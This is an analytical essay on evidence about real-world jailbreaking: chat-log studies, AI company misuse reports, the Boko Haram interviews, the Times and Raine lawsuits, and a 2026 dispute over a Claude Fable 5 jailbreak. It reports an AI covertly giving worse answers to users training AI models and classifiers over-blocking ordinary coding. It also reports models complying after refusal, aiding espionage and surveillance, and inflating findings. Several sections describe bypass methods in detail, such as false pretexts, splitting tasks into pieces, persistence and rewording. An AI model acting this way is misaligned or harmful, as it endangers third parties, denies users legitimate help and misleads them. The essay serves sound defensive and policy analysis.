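Here X is the score of a random message from one group and Y the score of a random message from the other. A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups do not overlap. Creo and colleagues treated a δ between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fell in that range. The largest difference was in length, where δ was 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If we ignore ties, a random message from a successful jailbreak was longer than a random normal one 60% of the time. Successful jailbreaks also scored slightly lower on vocabulary variety and on the compression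 measure, but longer texts tend to score lower on both.

Specialists did not write very differently from the general public. Some of the biggest gaps were between the two DEF CON contests, whose participants came from the same community. But when Creo and colleagues read samples from the contests and ShareGPT, they found that in most conversations people were asking general questions or testing what the system could do, perhaps in preparation for a jailbreak, rather than attempting one.

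This appears to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and grew longer over the year. Both findings can be true because prompts that people write up and publish as jailbreaks are unusual, whereas most of the "jailbreaks" counted by Creo and colleagues are probably just rude or sexual messages. Shen and colleagues also found no reliable relation between a prompt's length and how often it worked.

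The main weakness of the complexity study is its toxicity filter, which counts an insult as a jailbreak attempt but treats a dangerous request as normal if it is written in calm, professional language or split into innocent-looking pieces. The more skilfully someone disguises a request, the more likely the method is to misclassify it, so the study is poorly suited to detecting skill.

Complexity of language is also a doubtful measure of skill, because an expert can spend hours finding a short, plain sentence that works, while anyone can paste a long and intricate prompt. The results support the narrower claim that the typical person who got something toxic out of a chatbot in 2023 had not written anything elaborate. They don't show that similarly simple prompts would work on a well-defended product now.

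### Changes over time

Only WildChat has dated conversations over a long enough period to show a trend. Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same from month to month, while the toxicity of the answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same drop and attributed it to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June. In April and May, the chatbot's messages had been toxic more often than the users'.

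Shen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and found almost no difference in how often they answered forbidden questions, with or without a jailbreak. The update seems to have made the chatbot less obscene without making it much harder to trick. A toxicity detector could not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

Creo and colleagues argue that human ingenuity limits jailbreaks, so defenders can expect to catch up with ordinary users and need not prepare for an endless arms race. Part of their evidence is that none of the 12 measures followed a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are relatively common. But many other distributions also have no upper limit, and the measures did not follow a power law for normal conversations either. Their data also end in the spring or summer of 2024, before companies added strong classifiers to protect their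 models and gave attackers a reason to try harder.

One study concludes that academic research may be the only source of novel, complex jailbreaks, and that publishing such work is therefore especially risky. But hobbyists on Reddit and Discord had already produced prompts that worked on GPT-4 at least 95% of the time, so in 2023 the public did not need academics to defeat the best models. Caution about publication is still reasonable for other reasons.

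### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic see far more conversations than any public collection holds. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, information or writing. The study has no category for jailbreaks, and its sample leaves out deleted conversations, people who weren't logged in and accounts OpenAI had banned. Many of the people OpenAI had caught misusing ChatGPT are therefore missing. The later OpenAI study of 700,000 conversations counted harmful answers regardless of how users got them.

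*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them all. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. In safety investigations, authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts behind it.

In one group of conversations, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexual role-play. Each conversation alone might have looked like one person using a jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them for coordinating, because it does not generally ban an account for a single explicit conversation.

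Tamkin and colleagues also used the tool to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how worrying each conversation was and looked for groups where the classifiers disagreed with its ratings. The classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The model may still have refused in the conversations the classifiers missed. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. A count of flags would therefore have included some harmless conversations and left out most of the role-play.

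Even a perfect classifier would not show what a user intended. The researchers acknowledge that Clio cannot definitively establish intent, and that it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the clearest published flag rate, though only for a narrow subject. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out jailbreaks that fooled the classifiers and attempts on other subjects. It cannot be compared with the 5% from the public logs, most of which is sexual content.

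Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024, according to its report for that period, then 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It does not give the reasons for the bans, which can include using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The rise could come from growth in the number of users, better detection or a purge of automated accounts, and the figures don't show whether it is related to jailbreaking. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months and won 42,000, about one in nine. The number of people involved is also unclear, since one operator can run many accounts, as in the role-play case.

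## What investigations of single users and groups found in their logs

AI companies publish case studies in which their investigators follow one user or group across many conversations, and chat logs are central evidence in two lawsuits. These sources describe what people typed, which Anthropic's total of 11.4 million banned accounts does not. In some cases people worked hard to get past refusals, while in others they asked for nothing that a model would refuse.

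### Spies who said they were testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign that the company linked to the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

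Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a system or checking a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents that could not see the wider plan. The messages in this jailbreak were much like those a real security tester could truthfully have written.

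At the campaign's peak, the operators sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Anthropic estimates from this pace and other patterns that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack on it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

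The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. The company spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Anthropic does not say how many requests Claude refused, so outsiders can't tell how reliably the cover story worked.

Claude's output was useful but unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. They relied mostly on existing open-source hacking tools, and Claude probably gave them speed and labour more than new techniques. Even so, the confirmed victims included government agencies and major technology companies.

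### Second attempts and smaller pieces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on the effects of refusals. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which got past Claude's refusals with very little ingenuity.

One Iranian operator used free accounts, spread over 16 single-person organisations, to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused 90% of the openly malicious requests. The operator responded by breaking the work into harmless-looking web development jobs and spreading it over later, smaller sessions, which the safeguards handled less well. The operator ended up with working spyware that could record keystrokes and take screenshots, so a 90% refusal rate on a test set of plain requests might make safeguards look more effective than they were here.

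Two other Iranian units, which Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, ran 16 accounts between them. Claude refused when they openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda. But it often helped when they asked for surveillance software, including a browser extension that harvested the identities of social media users. A request to fix a bug in a browser extension may not reveal its purpose the way a request for a dossier on a dissident does.

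Users sometimes got Claude to comply just by persisting. In one of three Chinese cases involving the monitoring of dissent, Claude correctly refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

Anthropic believes with medium confidence that a government contractor ran a separate Chinese operation. The operator told Claude to play a senior analyst serving the Chinese government, and Claude then helped turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings that listed dissidents and ethnic minority groups as threats to stability. Role-play is a familiar jailbreak technique because it usually hides what the user wants, but this role nearly described the task.

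OpenAI has seen the same behaviour. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes Russian-language operators who asked for step-by-step coding help with malware after ChatGPT had blocked their direct requests. The refusals probably slowed the operators down. The refusals also left a record of what the operators wanted before they started asking for it in pieces, which is useful to an investigator.

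Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse Anthropic describes involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may be a sign that those models' stricter safeguards work, at least against the people Anthropic found. It also means the cases can't show how well the company's best defences would have stopped these operators.

### Propaganda that needed no jailbreak

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Their operators mostly asked for ordinary office work.

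The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They ran a fake research centre in Latin America as part of an effort to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that these researchers wrote much of its published material. The operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but this was a minority of the work.

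The operators' biggest success seems to have depended on a fake email address. In one of the internal reports, they claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

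Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given any campaign it disrupted. But OpenAI warned against believing the operators' own reports, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A status report found in the logs is good evidence of what an operator wanted a boss to believe. The Peruvian claim is more credible than the others because the press coverage matches it.

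The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write prose that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators therefore got real help from requests that any freelance writer might make.

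A model can't refuse such requests without also refusing a freelance writer who asks for the same thing. The deception was in the byline and the sender's address, which the operators could add outside the chat. Both groups did have to get around one safeguard, an access rule, which they did with VPNs that hide a user's location. But that rule applies before the model receives any text, so better refusal training would have made no difference.

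A model can refuse misuse much more easily when the user states a malicious purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of accounts that combined propaganda posts with mundane requests, such as code to automate logins, help extracting usernames from text, and edits to work reports.

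The Russian operators used OpenAI's service to write those work reports, so they described their plans, methods and supposed successes to a company that could read everything. Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. If they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI might have seen only a few forged documents and some unremarkable text.

### Where the Boko Haram reports come from

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that Boko Haram, the Nigeria-based jihadist group, was reportedly training its members to jailbreak AI models. This and similar reports come from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published on 10 July 2026. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

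ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports in *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* that around 2023, operatives of the Islamic State (ISIS) began teaching its West African affiliate, one of Boko Haram's factions, to use AI. Over several years, the operatives also supplied encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions, and advice on writing prompts and getting around restrictions. Former commanders told Juelich that the factions had set up AI teams of five to 20 people.

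Much of what these teams asked for did not require a jailbreak. Questions about vehicle repair or logistics look harmless, and some fighters asked how to get motorcycles across defensive trenches. Models did refuse questions about explosives, but one commander called the restrictions manageable because users could claim to need the details for something like a film. If one company's model still refused, they tried another's. The group used at least six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and needed only one of them to answer.

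These accounts describe determined attackers with modest technical skill, but they rest on memory. Nobody has published the conversations, so it is impossible to check how often the models refused, whether their answers were correct, or whether an attack would have failed without the models' help. The former fighters interviewed say that AI helped them build better bombs and drones. They may be right, but ISIS instructors were training them at the same time, so they would find it hard to separate the chatbot's contribution from the instructors'.

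The evidence is also old for this subject. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, and quotes Juelich's fairly careful wording that users had circumvented "some safeguards". Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. AI companies responded that their safeguards had improved significantly since the period in question. ASIS International doubts this and cites tests by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, in which models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

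Despite these weaknesses, interviews can reach people whom no company ever caught. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the findings raise the question of whether safeguards can work against trained networks with technical support and multiple accounts. The espionage and spyware cases, which are documented in logs, raise the same question.

### A newspaper accused of hacking

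Lawyers have also argued about whether a chatbot's user was an attacker. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on its articles without permission. It attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from those articles almost word for word.

OpenAI replied in a February 2024 motion to dismiss that the Times had paid someone to hack its products. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. It added that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way. On this account, the passages came from a jailbreak, and readers were not accidentally getting free copies of the newspaper.

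The Times answered that looking for evidence of copying is not hacking. In its March 2024 brief, it said it had only given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of an article and let the model continue. It also argued that the accusation was irrelevant, because OpenAI had not denied copying the articles to train its models.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. A language model continues text even before it gets any safety training, so a prompt that supplies an opening needs no elaborate trick. But someone who pastes in the start of an article already has part of it, and very few ordinary users would do this thousands of times. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often readers get articles this way, but much less for judging whether the model had memorised them, since a model can't reproduce hundreds of words of an article by luck.

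In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. The Times and other publishers then asked for a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, partly to answer the claim that they had manufactured their evidence. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which could still leave nearly 2,000 relevant ones. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order to hand over the sample.

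This is a sensible way to settle such an argument. The newspaper's tests can show that the model is able to reproduce an article, and a large sample of ordinary logs can show whether it does so for users who aren't trying to make it.

### A teenager who changed the stated purpose

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations and sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that it could discuss suicide for fiction, then answered questions he presented as research for a story. The complaint also states that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

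In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They alleged that in May 2024 the company had replaced the model's instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one to stay in the conversation.

In its defence, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product. OpenAI's terms forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its protective measures. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that the full record showed he had serious risk factors years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it had been programmed to act. At the end of 2025 the case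 had not gone to trial, and no court had ruled on the misuse defence.

If the family's account is right, Adam's actions fit the definition of a jailbreak, because he gave a false purpose to get past a refusal. The spies who posed as security testers did the same. But Adam had no technical skill, did not want to hurt anyone else, and by this account got the idea from the chatbot. Narayanan and colleagues divide users into everyday people, casual adversaries and determined attackers, and he fits none of these groups well.

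The misuse argument is stronger when a safeguard protects other people from the user. If someone lies to get help with a burglary, they bypass a safeguard meant to protect the householder, so it seems fair to partly blame the liar. But a refusal to discuss suicide methods exists to protect the person asking. A company that builds such a safeguard should expect some people in a crisis to try to get around it, because the desire to do so is part of the danger they are in.

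OpenAI could fairly answer that refusing every question about suicide would fail novelists who write about it, and that a model can't check who is really writing a novel. That is a good defence of the answer a stranger gets to a single message, but a weaker one in a long conversation with someone who has already disclosed suicidal thoughts, because the earlier messages make the fictional purpose much less believable. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. The most important design question may therefore be how much Adam's earlier messages affected the model's answers and the filters.

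### How investigators infer intent

A log records words, times and account details, and an investigator must infer the user's purpose from these. Rephrasing after a refusal is a common sign of misuse, especially if the new version asks for the same thing under a different pretext. Other signs are many attempts at one goal, a pace no human could keep up, and several accounts that share infrastructure or continue one another's work. Anthropic connected a second group of accounts to the Chinese contractor through shared infrastructure. It also treated the briefings as evidence of who the client was, because some recommended measures that only a government could carry out.

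Like rewording, the other signs can have innocent explanations. Programmers run automated jobs at night, and colleagues share a network. Anthropic noticed the same commercial VPN exit point in two of its Chinese surveillance cases. This is a useful lead, but many unrelated customers may use that exit point too.

A made-up example shows why investigators need more than one sign of harmful intent. Suppose that 100 of a million users intend serious harm. Of these, 80 rephrase a request after a refusal, and so do 2% of the other users, or about 20,000 people. If investigators flagged everyone who rephrased, only about one in 250 of the flagged users would be harmful. Now suppose that half of the harmful users also run linked accounts, compared with one in a thousand of the others, and that the two signs are independent within each group. About 40 harmful users and 20 harmless ones would show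 both signs, so two in three of the users flagged for both would be harmful. But requiring both signs would miss 60 of the 100 harmful users.

Careful operators try to avoid being identified. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that used each account once to improve a piece of malware and then abandoned it. Others use somebody else's account. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners, who would have looked responsible for both.

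The case studies describe people who got caught. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the more dangerous users are now distinguished more by how well they organise AI agents than by their technical skill. That may be true of attackers in general, but skilled people who work quietly are the most likely to be missing from the sample. Anthropic also says that the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable it has found and are not typical of misuse.

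A company also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the operators the company disrupted seemed to be using several models. One such group, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' products. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

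In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on models installed on the agency's own machines. Claude's logs show how the consultant built the system but contain nothing about the people it now monitors.

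Whoever publishes a log also chooses the excerpts. An AI company has an interest in showing that its investigators catch spies, and Anthropic argues in its espionage report that defenders need the same abilities the attackers used, which is also a reason to buy Claude. Its admissions that Claude complied after further prompting are more convincing because they don't help the company. In the Raine case, the family quotes ChatGPT's worst replies, while OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT told Adam to seek help. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI says the family's excerpts need more context, but it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either account against them.

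## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government forced it offline because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The published accounts mostly agree on what the researchers did, and the dispute was over whether their method made anything dangerous possible.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the public with what Anthropic calls the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. The company had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, and testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking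 the safeguards.

At first, users complained that Fable 5 blocked too much. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Anthropic had also made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who wanted help training frontier language models, without telling them. After strong protests, the company agreed by Wednesday evening to switch those users openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

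Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House.

Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. A formal directive at 5:21 p.m. used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched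 the models off for everyone. The US had never used this authority to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### What the researchers did

The most detailed account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon paper because Anthropic showed it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers simply asked it to. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which they did by hand in several steps.

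The researchers reworded a request after a refusal and got what the safeguards had withheld, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. But a programmer might send the reworded request without knowing that the original would be refused. Moussouris denies that the researchers bypassed the safeguards. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she calls this the most valuable thing AI can do for them.

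The researchers probably got past a classifier rather than a trained refusal, because they also tried Mythos, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If they did get past a classifier, the best-known jailbreak of 2026 provides little evidence about how easily jailbreaks defeat RLHF.

Anthropic also says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris does not mention this, but she may count the code among the test scripts, since the obvious way to check a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

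### Whether it justified a shutdown

The government published little of its reasoning. Unnamed officials told Axios they did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the weakness or pausing access, but had dismissed the finding and was "overly confident".

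Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards keep that ability from Fable 5's users. If a small change of wording defeats one of them, an official may reasonably want the model offline until someone finds out what else gets through. AISI had already broken through the safeguards before the launch. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its model card that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it to long tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's technique worked on only some kinds of cyber request.

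Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce the same results as the Amazon technique. When it gave them the same code, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also argued that every model on the market is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models for them would essentially stop all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with published technical grounds.

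Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is an easy one. To learn whether the same request would release more of Mythos's ability, a tester would need to try it on code whose flaws only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

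About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They said that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. This undercuts the government's case but also contradicts Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The other signatories were judging the general value of such models to defenders.

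Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Still, Anthropic chose her, and hers is only one reading. Kahn relays a report that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made the dispute worse. The administration's view of her might explain why officials ignored her reading, but it doesn't show that she was wrong.

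### The repair and its price

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI, the government's testing centre, with verifying the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is odd because another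 part of the government had just shut the safeguards down.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that small wording changes could make jailbreak prompts work again after OpenAI had apparently blocked them, and nobody has published a similar test of the new classifier. Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's tests, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but those used a fixed toolkit.

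Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right at least about the second point. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it doesn't say how many more. Even a small error rate matters because people so often ask models to repair code. Suppose programmers send ten million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of those stops 990. If it also wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it stops about 10,000 harmless requests, or about ten for every request it correctly stops.

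This came on top of a safety margin that was already wide. Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
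| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin consists of the requests in the two lower categories that Anthropic blocks anyway. It makes jailbreaks harder because an attacker has to disguise a request more thoroughly. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, with the dangerous ones starting at 70. If it blocks everything above 60, a disguise that takes 15 points off a request scoring 70 gets it through. The same disguise fails if the classifier blocks everything above 40, and a modest trick then only gets through requests that were probably harmless anyway. The drawback is that the classifier also blocks every innocent request that scores between 40 and 70.

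Anthropic says that Amazon's technique reached only the margin. That seems right for the flaws the model found, since other models could find them too. It seems less true of the exploit demonstration, because writing exploits is in the high-risk category and Anthropic says it blocks their automatic generation. Anthropic can fairly reply that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, but it would then be arguing that the output was harmless rather than that the safeguard worked.

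The margin also stops people who have no interest in hacking. The Resilient Cyber article's writer was using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks when the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that the biology classifier now triggers on many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

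### Keeping conversations for 30 days

Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks. A classifier has to judge a conversation while it is happening, but an investigator may recognise an attack only later, by comparing many conversations. If Anthropic has already deleted them, it cannot see how the attacker got through or use the conversations to train a better classifier. When Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign, it needed ten days just to trace the operation.

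Anthropic concedes that its retention policy hurts it with customers. A bank or hospital that uses Fable 5 to repair its software has to leave that code, including its flaws, on another company's servers for a month. Retention helps most against techniques that attackers reuse.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no common measure of how serious the bypass was. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores:

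- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks or targets on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
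- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum determines a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, they assign CJS-0 without scoring anything else. Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards &amp; rates jailbreaks*).

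These rules explain the ratings in Anthropic's Log4Shell example. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been high. If the technique found only that one flaw, its breadth would have been 0, lowering the total. But assessors could have raised the level, because the rules specifically allow this for a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software, even when the technique is narrow. Today the capability gain is zero, so the same output gets CJS-0, even if the technique takes no skill and anyone can find it online.

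Amazon's technique was easy to use, and anyone could find it once the newspapers had described it. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, its capability gain is zero and it rates CJS-0. If the government was right that it gave access to part of Mythos, it could rate much higher. Fable 5 was jailbroken on either view, so a customer or an official cannot judge from the word "jailbroken" alone how much harm became possible.

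One weakness of the scale is that its baseline includes other companies' models. When a competitor with poor safeguards catches up in capability, the rating of an existing jailbreak falls, even though nobody has fixed anything and the victims are no safer. Each company could excuse its own failures by pointing to the others. Capability gain is a good measure of what an attacker would lose if one company fixed its model, but not of the total danger.

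CNAS proposes four different criteria. One of them, depth, is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task in which the model acts. Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, which would distinguish Amazon's request from the AISI jailbreak that lasted through agentic work. Resilient Cyber objects that a score for the technique alone leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does far more damage if the model controls a company's live systems than if it answers customers' questions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has had the same problem. US federal agencies relied on it for years to decide which flaws to repair first, but the government has now replaced it for that purpose, partly because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

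Ferreira reported on a framework that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November. Like Anthropic's draft, it is in the style of CVSS, and the two have much in common. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Who should do the grading

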